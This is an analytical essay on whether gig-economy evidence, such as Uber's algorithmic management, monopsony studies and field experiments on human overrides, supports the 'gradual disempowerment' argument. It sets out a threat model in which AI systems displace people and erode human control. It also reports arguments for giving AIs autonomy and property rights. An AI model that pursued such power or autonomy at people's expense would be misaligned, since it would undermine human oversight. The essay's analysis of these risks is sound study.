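# Whether gig-economy evidence supports gradual disempowerment arguments about AI

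## The gradual disempowerment argument and how labour platforms manage people

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, caused by artificial intelligence (AI) replacing people step by step, without a sudden takeover. A labour platform is a company whose app matches customers with workers and sets the terms of the work. Examples include Uber, an American ride-hailing company, and Deliveroo, a British food delivery company. The work they offer is often called gig work. Since the early 2010s, such companies have used software for much of the work that dispatchers and supervisors used to do, including handing out jobs, setting pay, collecting ratings and closing accounts.

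Labour platforms have operated long enough to leave trip records, surveys and court judgments, so writers sometimes offer them as an early test of the disempowerment argument. The test involves two separate questions. The first is whether workers have lost control to the companies behind the apps. The second is whether such a loss is evidence about humans losing control to AI, which depends on what the argument claims and what the software does.

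### The argument in six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They later published it as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and apply the word to whole economies and governments as well as to AI systems. They make the following six claims.

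1. Economies, cultures and states currently produce results that people broadly want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two forces keep them that way: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the fact that they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both forces weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
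5. The systems act on one another. A company can turn profit into political influence, for instance, and the influence into rules that bring more profit.
6. If many systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues class this as an existential catastrophe, because they expect the loss to be permanent and possibly fatal.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting, striking, or refusing to work in industries they dislike. Implicit control requires no intention. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues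 point to states that live off oil revenue as a partial exception, because their governments depend less on citizens and are freer to ignore them. They think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. The two forms also depend on each other, since a strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers.

In this account, competition drives disempowerment even if nobody seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, perhaps until the cautious firms can no longer compete. Firms also have other incentives to replace people with AI. They can copy software for the price of computing time, while a skilled person takes years to train. Human labour also comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few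 equivalents for AI. Once people expect a task to be automated, they stop investing in the skills for it, which speeds up the change. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this, because the problem is the incentives of the institutions that use the systems.

The argument describes two possible degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer through capital income or state payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Ordinary statistics might look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

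### One ride-hailing job, from offer to deactivation

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what managers did in assigning work and in monitoring, paying, evaluating and dismissing workers. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of it among drivers for Uber and its American rival Lyft. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) gives the fullest official description of a single job, covering how the app worked in London in 2016. For later years, much of the detail comes from Uber's own pages, which are good evidence of how the company designed its rules but weaker evidence of how fairly it applies them.

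Someone or something first has to choose the driver. In a taxi company, the dispatcher assigned calls over the radio, and cabs and shifts at the garage, and could sell this power. KQED, in *Tip or Bribe*, reported a survey of 621 San Francisco taxi drivers in which 61% said they always paid daily tips to company staff. Of those, 55% said they paid because they had to. One driver remembered a radio dispatcher who kept a black book and told him he owed for two airport calls.

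Uber's software calculates which driver gets each request. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the app originally gave each request to the closest free driver. It now waits a few seconds, gathers nearby requests and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. In the company's example, two passengers who would have waited two and nine minutes wait four minutes each. The matching also depends on vehicle type and airport queues. Automating the choice removed a discretion that San Francisco dispatchers had abused, which complicates any argument that human judgement is what should be preserved.

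When Uber offered a London driver a trip in 2016, the driver saw the passenger's first name and rating and had ten seconds to answer before the app tried the next closest driver. The destination stayed hidden until the passenger was in the car. Uber now promises American drivers the estimated fare, pickup point and dropoff point before they accept (*More transparency with Upfront Fares*, 2025). But it has at times made such information depend on how many requests a driver accepts. In California it limited these details to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests, according to its *Upcoming changes to the Driver app*. In Australia it offered the length and direction of a trip to drivers in its higher loyalty tiers who kept an acceptance rate of 85%. Uber's *Trip Radar* lets drivers browse nearby requests and ask for the ones they like, although the software still decides who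 gets them. Like a taxi dispatcher, Uber chooses who hears about a trip, but it also decides, for a whole city at once, how much drivers may know when they answer.

In 2016, Uber penalised drivers for refusing trips. Drivers whose acceptance rate fell below 80% received warnings, which escalated to the app logging them off for ten minutes if they declined three trips in a row. Under the dispatchers, the penalties had been personal. San Francisco drivers who did not tip described waiting three hours and getting cabs without working brakes. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton in *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, Uber's position after the judgment was that repeated refusals had carried no repercussions since 2017.

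Uber's London app gave drivers turn-by-turn directions. Drivers could ignore them, but Uber might cut their pay if the passenger complained about the route. New drivers also received in writing the kind of instructions on conduct that a supervisor might once have given in person, including which topics of conversation to avoid.

Pay has changed more than any other step. In 2016 the London app calculated the fare from time and distance and multiplied it when demand was high. Uber kept 20% of the fares of the two drivers whose claims the courts examined. The platform's share of the customer's payment is called its take rate, and drivers knew what it was when it was a fixed percentage. Fortune (2016) described how Uber had separated the rider's price from the driver's pay in the United States. The rider agreed to a price in advance, while the driver still earned a rate per mile and per minute.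 If a driver found a short cut, the driver earned less, the passenger paid the same, and Uber kept the difference.

In 2021, Uber introduced Upfront Fares in some American cities. Under this system, drivers receive a single fare offer for each trip, calculated from several factors. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists the trip's length and duration, traffic, past earnings in the area, and the chance of getting another trip quickly at the destination. The Markup, in *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), noted that the full set of factors was unclear. Uber stopped posting time and distance rates, and drivers cannot switch back to them, though they typically keep the offered fare if they find a shorter route. The change gave drivers the trip details they had been asking for but took away the published rates. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the city council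 set taxi fares.

After the trip the passenger rates the driver from 1 to 5, and this rating replaces a supervisor's opinion. In London in 2016, drivers with at least 200 trips and an average below 4.4 went through a series of "quality interventions", and Uber removed those whose ratings did not recover. In the United States, a driver's average is based on the last 500 ratings, and each city has its own minimum. Uber (2023) told Minnesota officials that the minimum in Minneapolis and St Paul was 4.5, the lowest in the country. Even a driver who got five stars from half of those 500 passengers and four stars from the other half would average only 4.5, exactly the minimum. Uber says it discards low ratings that reflect traffic, prices or other things outside the driver's control.

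Software also checks for fraud, where taxi managers had to rely on their own suspicions. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* describes a photograph that must match the account holder's profile picture, and automated systems and human specialists that look for fake trips, padded distances and manipulated location data. For couriers, a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than GPS estimates and other couriers' times can count as fraud. The grounds for losing access can also widen. In July 2025, Uber wrote in its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) that it never used phone sensor data to trigger an account review. By August 2026, its general American policy listed sensor data that indicates serious violations, such as driving unusually far over the speed limit, among the reasons for losing access.

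The last step is deactivation, the suspension or closing of an account, which ends access to work on that platform. In a taxi company, a manager fired the driver or a dispatcher turned the driver away by saying there were no cabs that day. According to Uber, expired documents and failed photo checks are among the most common causes of lost access. In *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), Uber states that a real person evaluates every appeal. It is less specific about the original decision, saying that manual reviews "will always play a role". In Colorado, where state law makes the deactivation policy enforceable as a term of the driver's contract, drivers have 30 days to appeal and Uber normally has 14 days to answer.

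### Why contractor status matters

Platforms have usually signed drivers up as independent contractors, who legally run their own businesses and so carry the costs and the risk. Uber's London drivers, for example, paid for the car, fuel, insurance and licence. Contractors paid by the trip also earn nothing while waiting, so a surplus of drivers costs the drivers more than it costs the company.

The drivers in the London case sought the status of "worker", which in British law sits between employee and self-employed. It would entitle them to the national minimum wage and paid annual leave. Uber argued that they were self-employed and that, even if they were workers, they were working only when they had a passenger on board. The second point mattered almost as much as the first, because a minimum wage is worth far less if waiting time does not count. The UK Supreme Court upheld the ruling in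 the drivers' favour on both points.

All of this predates apps. *The Los Angeles Taxi Workers Alliance* (Leavitt and Blasi, 2009) describes how a Los Angeles taxi owner persuaded the city council in the mid-1980s to let companies turn employees into contractors. Drivers who had received a guaranteed percentage of the day's income now started each day owing the company money. They lost the right to belong to a union, wage and hour protections, and compensation for injuries. A 2006 survey by the same researchers found that the median driver worked 72 hours a week and median earnings were $8.39 an hour. The Brennan Center found that most taxi drivers in New York were also contractors outside core labour law.

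Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to prefer AI partly because human labour is regulated much more heavily than machines. Contractor status gave taxi companies, and later platforms, a similar way to escape labour law while still using human drivers.

### Discretion, voice and the two kinds of worker power

Discretion is a person's power to decide how, when, for whom and on what terms to do a piece of work. A worker can gain discretion over one of these while losing it over another. Uber drivers choose when and how long to work, and they may also work for competitors. Their discretion over which jobs to take has varied with the information in the offer and the penalty for refusing. They have almost no discretion over price. In 2016 a London driver could accept less than the app's fare but never more, and an American driver today can only accept or decline the offer. Drivers can choose a route,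 but ratings and conduct rules govern much of the rest of how they do the work.

Whether Uber drivers have lost discretion also depends on whom they are compared with. Leavitt and Blasi concluded that Los Angeles taxi drivers had only one significant decision left, how many hours they worked, and many of those drivers already had satellite tracking attached to their meters. Compared with them, an Uber driver who can see the fare and destination and decline the trip has not obviously lost discretion. A comparison with the owner-drivers who founded the city's first taxi cooperatives in 1977 would give a different result. In *Uber and the Dark Arts of Algorithmic Management*, Rollert (2026) traces the ambition to take decisions away from workers to Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose 1911 book on scientific management called for rules to "replace the judgment of the individual workman".

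Voice is workers' power, individually or collectively, to question, contest and help change the rules they work under. An appeal against deactivation is a narrow form of voice because it can reverse one decision but leaves the rule unchanged. In an example Rollert gives from the late 2010s, Uber let drivers request trips in a chosen direction, usually towards home, and then cut the rate for those trips by 30%. Drivers protested and Uber later suspended the cut, but drivers had little say in the decision to introduce it.

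Voice gets its force from power, and sociologists divide workers' power into two kinds. Erik Olin Wright called the leverage that workers get from their position in the economy structural power, and the leverage they get from unions and other organisations associational power. Beverly Silver divided structural power further, into the bargaining power of workers who are scarce and that of workers who can halt production by stopping work at a crucial point. The San Francisco taxi trade provides a small example of scarcity. When drivers began leaving for Uber and Lyft, the shortage gave those who remained more bargaining power. One driver who had stopped tipping the cashiers told KQED that the shortage protected him from reprisals, and another said that his company had lowered its Saturday night rental fee. Associational power takes longer to build, and contractor status makes building it harder,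 although Los Angeles taxi drivers formed an alliance in 2005, two decades after they had ceased to be employees.

Structural power is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by implicit control, but on the scale of a single trade. In both cases, people have influence because somebody needs their work.

### People replaced and people directed

Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about AI replacing people, so applying their argument to labour platforms extends it. They do not mention gig work, Uber or algorithmic management anywhere in the paper, its appendix or its references. They come closest when they predict that unions will lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives, and when they observe that people have already delegated a small share of economic choices to automated systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics.

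Extending the argument to labour platforms is awkward because platforms still need the people they direct. In ride-hailing, software mainly displaced dispatchers and supervisors. The apps cannot sell rides without drivers, so drivers keep the implicit control that comes from being needed until robotaxis take over the driving. The control that drivers did lose went to other people. Uber's staff and owners decided to minimise waiting times, set a minimum rating and withdraw the published rates, and they can reverse any of those decisions at any time.

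## What the argument predicts for platform work

Evidence from platform work can help test four claims in the disempowerment argument. The table lists each claim, what should be true of labour platforms if it is right, and what would count against it.

| Claim | Expected on platforms if true | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition claim:** firms that keep human discretion lose to firms that remove it | Removing discretion raises profits or improves service. Platforms that leave more decisions to people lose customers or copy their rivals. | Platforms that leave more decisions to people do just as well. Control is tightest where a platform has few rivals. |
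| **Persistence claim:** people do not regain discretion and voice once they have lost them | Concessions are rare or minor, or companies withdraw them when the pressure eases. | Workers win back decisions, or a say in the rules, and keep them for years. |
| **Dependence claim:** institutions serve people because they need them, and stop when the need ends | Terms improve when drivers are scarce and worsen when they are plentiful. Drivers lose leverage where robotaxis can replace them. | Terms do not follow scarcity, or drivers keep good terms after the company stops needing them. |
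| **Influence claim:** companies turn economic gains from automation into political power that weakens correction | Platforms spend their gains on politics and get weaker rules in return. | Governments and courts impose costly rules against the platforms' opposition, and the rules last. |

Kulveit and colleagues' competition claim is about managers' decisions, such as choosing investments and suppliers. On a labour platform, the closest equivalent is the dispatcher's choice of driver, whereas hiding a trip's destination takes a decision away from the worker. Evidence that matching software outperforms dispatchers would therefore support the claim as they stated it, but evidence that hiding destinations is profitable would support only an extension of the claim to workers.

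Worker-owned platforms come closest to a direct test of the competition claim. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has its own software for matching couriers with orders and calculating routes. Couriers in such a cooperative can decide together what delivery times are acceptable and what the software should optimize for. If cooperatives like these took a large share of the market, that would be strong evidence against the competition claim. Christiaens (2024), who is sympathetic to them, thinks they face serious challenges in becoming a realistic alternative. But a cooperative can stay small for lack of capital or customers, so its size alone is weak evidence about whether its couriers have too much discretion.

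The original argument does not require platform workers' loss of influence to be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to become irreversible after AI has displaced people, and platforms have not displaced drivers in most places. Drivers could regain much of their influence today without contradicting the argument, so lasting losses would support it more than recoveries would weaken it. Even lasting losses would cover only about fifteen years, which is a short time from which to infer permanence.

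Kulveit and colleagues support the dependence claim mainly with the history of states. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers invested in schools and extended political rights. They think this need helps explain how South Korea and Taiwan moved from autocracy to democracy within two generations. Platforms allow a quicker test, because the supply of drivers can change within months. Ordinary supply and demand also predicts better pay when drivers are scarce, so it is more informative to look at what happens to drivers when a company can do without them.

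Lobbying by platforms, including over the European Union's platform work directive, is also only weak evidence for the influence claim, because businesses can shape policy without automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public opinion without automation. A Los Angeles taxi owner persuaded the city council to change drivers' status decades before Uber existed. Stronger evidence would show that a company spent money saved through automation on political campaigns, and that those campaigns led to rules that let it save more.

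### Market power as a rival explanation

A platform might tighten its control over drivers because competitors force it to, or because drivers have nowhere better to go. Economists call the second situation monopsony, where an employer has enough power over a labour market to pay less than it would have to if it faced more competition for workers. Monopsony is the opposite of the pressure the competition claim describes, although both can lead to low pay and strict rules.

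Economists measure this power by how many workers, or hours of work, a company loses when it cuts pay. If a small cut drives most workers away, the company has little power. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* found a labour supply elasticity of only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters pay people to do small online tasks. At that elasticity, a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work. This suggests that requesters have more power than one would expect, given how easily workers can switch to another requester's task.

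Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, built a model of a ride-hailing platform that sets both the fare and the share of it that the platform keeps. He fitted it to public data on Uber from around 2017 and estimated that the company's power over drivers lowered their earnings by 15%. The same model implies that Uber faced strong competition for passengers, but in the model this competition does not turn low driver pay into cheap fares. Lower fares would attract more passengers and lengthen waiting times, so Uber makes more profit by keeping the difference. The estimate of Uber's power depends partly on the assumption that the company sets prices to maximise profit. But the model accurately predicted the effect of a minimum pay rule in Seattle, which Fisher had not used to fit it.

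In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) combined experiments that randomly varied Uber drivers' pay with a natural experiment in which some drivers had access to a competing platform. They calculated an implied markdown, which is roughly the share of the value of a driver's work that Uber's estimated power over drivers would let it keep. Access to one competitor reduced the markdown from 68% to about 50%, which shows that a rival platform strengthened drivers' position. The size of Uber's power is still far from settled, because Fisher's estimate corresponds to a markdown of only about a fifth in standard models.

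The two explanations predict different outcomes when a second platform enters a city. The competition claim predicts that both companies will remove discretion faster to avoid falling behind, while monopsony predicts that drivers will gain because they can leave. But platforms compete for passengers and drivers in separate markets. A company may have little market power over passengers but a lot over drivers, as Fisher found for Uber. Such a company has both a reason to squeeze drivers and the ability to do so. A study that counts a city's platforms without separating the two markets therefore cannot distinguish the two effects.

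### Control at work before the apps

Employers were tightening control over workers long before platforms existed, so the evidence from platform work may show only the latest stage of an old conflict. Richard Edwards called the workplace a "contested terrain" in 1979. In his account, managers keep finding new ways to get more value from labour, and workers keep resisting and sometimes change the outcome. He divided control into directing work, evaluating it, and disciplining workers. Assembly lines directed workers by setting their pace. After the Second World War, large firms relied more on job descriptions, formal rules and promotion ladders.

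In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) extended this history to software. They reviewed research from several disciplines and found six methods of control, two for each part of Edwards's scheme. Companies use software to direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and recommending actions, to evaluate them by recording their behaviour and collecting ratings, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding them. Uber has used all six: it has hidden destinations from drivers, suggested routes, tracked locations, collected star ratings, deactivated accounts and offered loyalty tiers. The review also describes how workers resist through individual workarounds, organising, public argument and lawsuits.

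In Edwards's account, control grows when employers get new technology, and workers sometimes push it back. The persistence claim also predicts the growth, but not lasting recoveries by workers. Edwards argues that employers tighten control because they need the labour and want more from it, whereas in the disempowerment argument they stop needing it. Closer monitoring of drivers may therefore be a sign that a platform still depends on them, which makes it hard to use as evidence for the argument.

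A third account comes from republican political philosophy, which treats freedom as the absence of uncontrolled power. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other cannot control. Interference includes penalizing an option as well as removing it. When Uber logged London drivers off for declining three trips in a row, drivers could still decline, but declining had become a worse option. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that software increases this power because it can interfere more often and in finer detail than a human supervisor.

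The republican account also makes company promises weaker evidence against the persistence claim. Neither higher pay nor a voluntary concession ends domination in this sense, because the company can withdraw it. If Uber shows drivers more about each trip, they gain discretion, but they gain voice only if they can stop Uber from hiding the information again. A fair test should therefore record how long a concession lasts and who can reverse it.

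### Why it matters who gained the power

Muldoon and Raekstad hold that a company's owners and managers are the ones who dominate gig workers. They would say the same if the software needed almost no human intervention, because people chose to introduce it and choose to keep it running. They mention a harder case, in which a legislator sets up a regime of automatons and then dies, leaving its subjects under a power that nobody living controls. They leave open whether an impersonal system can dominate anyone. Uber is very different from that case because its staff still set the rules.

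Kulveit and colleagues note that much of the existing debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They are also concerned with power passing to AI systems at the expense of people generally, perhaps because the systems work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Drivers' losses to managers and shareholders are an example of concentration. They may be unjust, but humans as a whole have not lost control. The conclusion about AI follows only if the managers and shareholders lose control too.

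Competition could provide that step. If a manager who restored published pay rates would lose the business to a rival, neither that manager nor any successor has real power to restore them. But if Uber has market power, its managers could treat drivers better and have chosen not to. Strict control would then be evidence about people using power over other people. So the cause of tighter control matters more for the argument about AI than its extent.

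### What the critics say

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, as when profit buys influence that brings more profit. He thinks they leave out feedback that would slow this down, above all people organising against it. His examples run from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because institutions differ. The European Union, for example, has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States.

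Platform work is a good test of this objection because similar apps operate under different laws and drivers have protested in many places. Resistance alone would not prove Jedlička right. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so drivers' gains would also have to last.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution corrects another, the correction can shift the burden instead of removing it. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their wages. Their incomes recover, but they now depend on government payments, and the government has less reason to listen to them because it no longer relies on their taxes.

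A law that sets minimum pay for drivers makes them rely less on their bargaining power and more on legislators and regulators. This is a reasonable exchange today because governments still need citizens' votes and taxes. But the shifted-burden argument could easily become impossible to refute, since one can describe any successful law as a burden moved elsewhere. To be testable, the argument has to predict that the institution that takes over will be easier for companies to capture, or less dependent on the people it protects. A platform law that survived years of company opposition would give the argument no support.

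The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different doubt in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025), asking when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that people were already copying the Chinese AI model DeepSeek cheaply, and he expects decentralised AI with many human owners and many checks and balances. He added that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite like this, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems to either.

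Caldwell and Oehlsen's results give Cowen some support. A single driver has little power over Uber, but a second app improves the driver's position without any organised action. It still leaves a markdown of about half, so it is a weak check. Human ownership has done less for drivers. Uber has had human owners throughout, and they have benefited from some of the decisions that reduced drivers' discretion.

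In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Cowen had answered an argument nobody made. He argued that competition would be enough to make owners hand over their decisions one by one, so people could lose influence even if AI systems never colluded. In his view, people had influence as long as power required the cooperation of many of them, which was enough without their being in control as a single group. This reply relies heavily on the competition claim, so evidence that platforms can leave decisions to people and still prosper would weaken it.

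Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, accepts that humans may lose most of their relative power but disputes that this must harm them. People who no longer worked could live off their property, as many retirees do, if the law continued to protect it. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many stayed rich or became richer. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly within the law. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property would have a reason not to undermine the rules that protect everyone's property.

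Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they depended on their people, and they expect weaker limits on governments once that dependence ends. Platform work provides little evidence on this disagreement, because most of what drivers lost was never their property. A driver may own the car, but the company controls the account, the ratings and access to passengers. The closest test is whether courts enforce drivers' legal entitlements against a company that would profit from ignoring them. People who live mainly on wages would also need someone to give them assets before the protection Barnett describes could apply to them.

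Mowshowitz's most important point for platform work is that those in power need people to do the work only "for now". Almost every success that drivers have had against platforms dates from a time when the platforms needed them. Such successes are compatible with the disempowerment argument, and the dependence claim predicts some of them. Robotaxis are the main opportunity to see what happens to drivers' leverage as platforms begin to need them less.

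### How far one finding should move a belief

Many findings about platforms fit both the disempowerment argument and ordinary employer power, so they can settle little between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the disempowerment argument a 20% chance of being right and gives the other 80% to the view that ordinary employer power explains what platforms do. A study then finds that platforms monitor drivers more closely than they did ten years ago. If this finding was 90% likely under the disempowerment argument and 80% likely under the other view, it raises the argument's chance of being right from 20% to only about 22%.

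Bayes' rule gives the new belief. Multiply each starting belief by the probability of the finding under it, then divide the result for the disempowerment argument by the total:

- Disempowerment argument: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- Ordinary employer power: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- New belief in the disempowerment argument: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64) = about 22%

The belief has risen by two percentage points, even though the finding was exactly what the argument predicted. A study might instead find that platforms that gave decisions back to drivers lost business to rivals that did not. If this finding was 60% likely under the disempowerment argument but only 20% likely under ordinary employer power, the belief would rise from 20% to about 43%, because 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) ≈ 0.43. The second finding is less likely than the first if the argument is right, but it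 is much stronger evidence because it is unlikely under ordinary employer power.

Ten weak findings like the first would together raise the belief from 20% to about 45% if they were independent. Ten surveys of drivers on the same app are not independent, because one company's policy could produce the same answers in all of them.

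## Field experiments on whether removing human discretion pays

A company can measure how removing human discretion affects its output or profits by taking certain decisions away from randomly chosen workers or stores and comparing them with the rest. Experiments like this are the most direct evidence on the competition claim. Most of them concern the discretion of managers and buyers, which is what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, but a few involve gig workers.

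### Gig workers supervising an AI agent

One of the most recent experiments took place on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, where customer service workers are remote gig workers paid per chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba randomly divided 647 of these workers into two groups in August 2024. In one group, 302 workers supervised an AI agent, built on a large language model, that talks to customers and carries out the steps needed to solve their problems. The agent took only standardised enquiries, which made up about 6% of chats, and workers could take over from it at any point. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

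Over 17 days, standardised chats became 16.8% shorter in the AI group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. There was no detectable change in how often customers came back with the same problem within a week, so the AI seems to have solved problems about as well as people did. Workers in the AI group also did slightly better on the chats they still handled alone. Across all chats, time fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in quality.

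The AI agent finished only 35% of its chats without a person stepping in. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, ratings were 0.52 points lower than in similar chats that people had handled throughout. When workers took over only after monitoring software detected a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower. Wang and colleagues think the first drop was smaller because workers stepped in early. But the experiment did not randomise which chats workers took over early, and chats with frustrated customers are hard to match with ordinary ones. The evidence for the value of workers' judgement is therefore weaker than the evidence that AI saved time.

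Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, before it could know whether lower ratings would drive customers away. This fits the competition claim that companies will adopt AI quickly for gains they can measure, but the decision alone does not show that pressure from rivals forced Alibaba to act.

### Who hands out the work

Peru's environmental enforcement agency let software assign cases to some of the legal analysts who process cases against companies, much as a ride-hailing company replaces its dispatchers with software. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases from August to December 2023. An algorithm chose the cases for 56 randomly selected analysts, while managers chose them for another 39. Analysts whose managers assigned their cases finished 44% of them on time. Algorithmic assignment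 lowered that rate by about 5 percentage points, but the evidence is weak because a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time by chance alone.

The managers seem to have known which analysts could handle difficult work. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive complex ones. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points, and most of the lost productivity came from complex cases. The algorithm had no information about analysts' writing or reliability, and the agency ran the software before it had hired some of the analysts. But the experiment may also overstate the managers' advantage, because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about. And since a public agency has no rivals, the experiment cannot show whether competition would hurt a firm that kept managers in charge.

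The agency also tried giving analysts advice without taking any decisions away from managers. When it displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates for a case, analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish it on time. The benefit appeared mainly in cases managers had assigned, and some of it may have come from analysts putting cases with suggested dates ahead of those without.

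In an Alibaba warehouse, by contrast, workers were considerably more productive when their assignments seemed to come from an algorithm. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half the workers to get their lists of products to collect from a machine and half to get them from a person. The same rule generated both groups' lists, so the machine's decisions were no better and no worker lost any discretion. Workers in the machine group thought the process was fairer and collected products 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently over 15 days. The experiment took place in 2019 with only 50 workers, according to Olin Blog (2021), a business school's news site, but a second experiment with different warehouse workers replicated the main results.

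The warehouse results suggest that software can give a company an advantage without making better decisions, because workers may resent an assignment less when no person seems to have chosen it. San Francisco taxi drivers who had to tip dispatchers for good calls would have had reason to prefer a machine. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports a related effect, but in a simulated workplace where participants mined materials to make a tool. However, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment on performance reviews, found that AI improved the feedback and made employees more productive, but telling them that the feedback came from AI made them less productive.

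### When buyers and managers overrule the software

The longest of these experiments took place at an American retailer of car parts, where software flagged underperforming products for removal from stores. The company's buyers could overrule it, and did so more than half the time. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

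For new products, however, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had no sales history for these products, but buyers could ask their contacts at parts suppliers what was selling. The overrides still reduced profits overall because most car parts had been on the market for years.

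*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on price overrides at Zalando, a German online fashion retailer. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country, and its category managers can override it by lowering the price further. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Zalando took the half of the managers' overrides that it expected to perform worst and blocked a random selection of them. Blocking them raised profit on the affected products by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because some groups of products were losing money at the managers' prices. The managers set the same discount in every country, while the software could adjust discounts to local demand.

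The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked all overrides, regardless of their expected quality, for a random selection of products and found no significant effect on profit. Blocking the overrides it expected to do well reduced profit. Category managers follow fashion trends closely, so they may know things about demand that are missing from the sales data. Two weeks may also be too short to show the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

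Both companies, then, would have lost some profit by removing people from every decision. Huelden and colleagues propose letting managers overrule the software only when the managers are forecast to do well. Managers would keep some influence, but software would decide when they could use it. A company could therefore continue to profit from human judgement while giving the people who exercise it less and less control.

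### Workers who ignore the advice

Many companies leave workers free to ignore their software. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran an experiment in a Japanese vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock. The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were reluctant to follow the advice. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), they blamed the extra work it created. They were more willing to follow the algorithm once it took their own forecasts into account, so workers may use software more if they have a say in it.

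An online education company tried compulsion instead. Its sales staff had underused an algorithm that matched them with potential customers, often trying it only on unpromising ones. For three weeks, the company required some staff to use the algorithm and barred others from using it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* found that being forced to use the algorithm raised staff's voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points over the following month. The study attributes this to staff having seen how well the algorithm worked with good prospects. In cases like this, workers keep the right to decide but choose to exercise it less, which fits the gradual part of the disempowerment argument.

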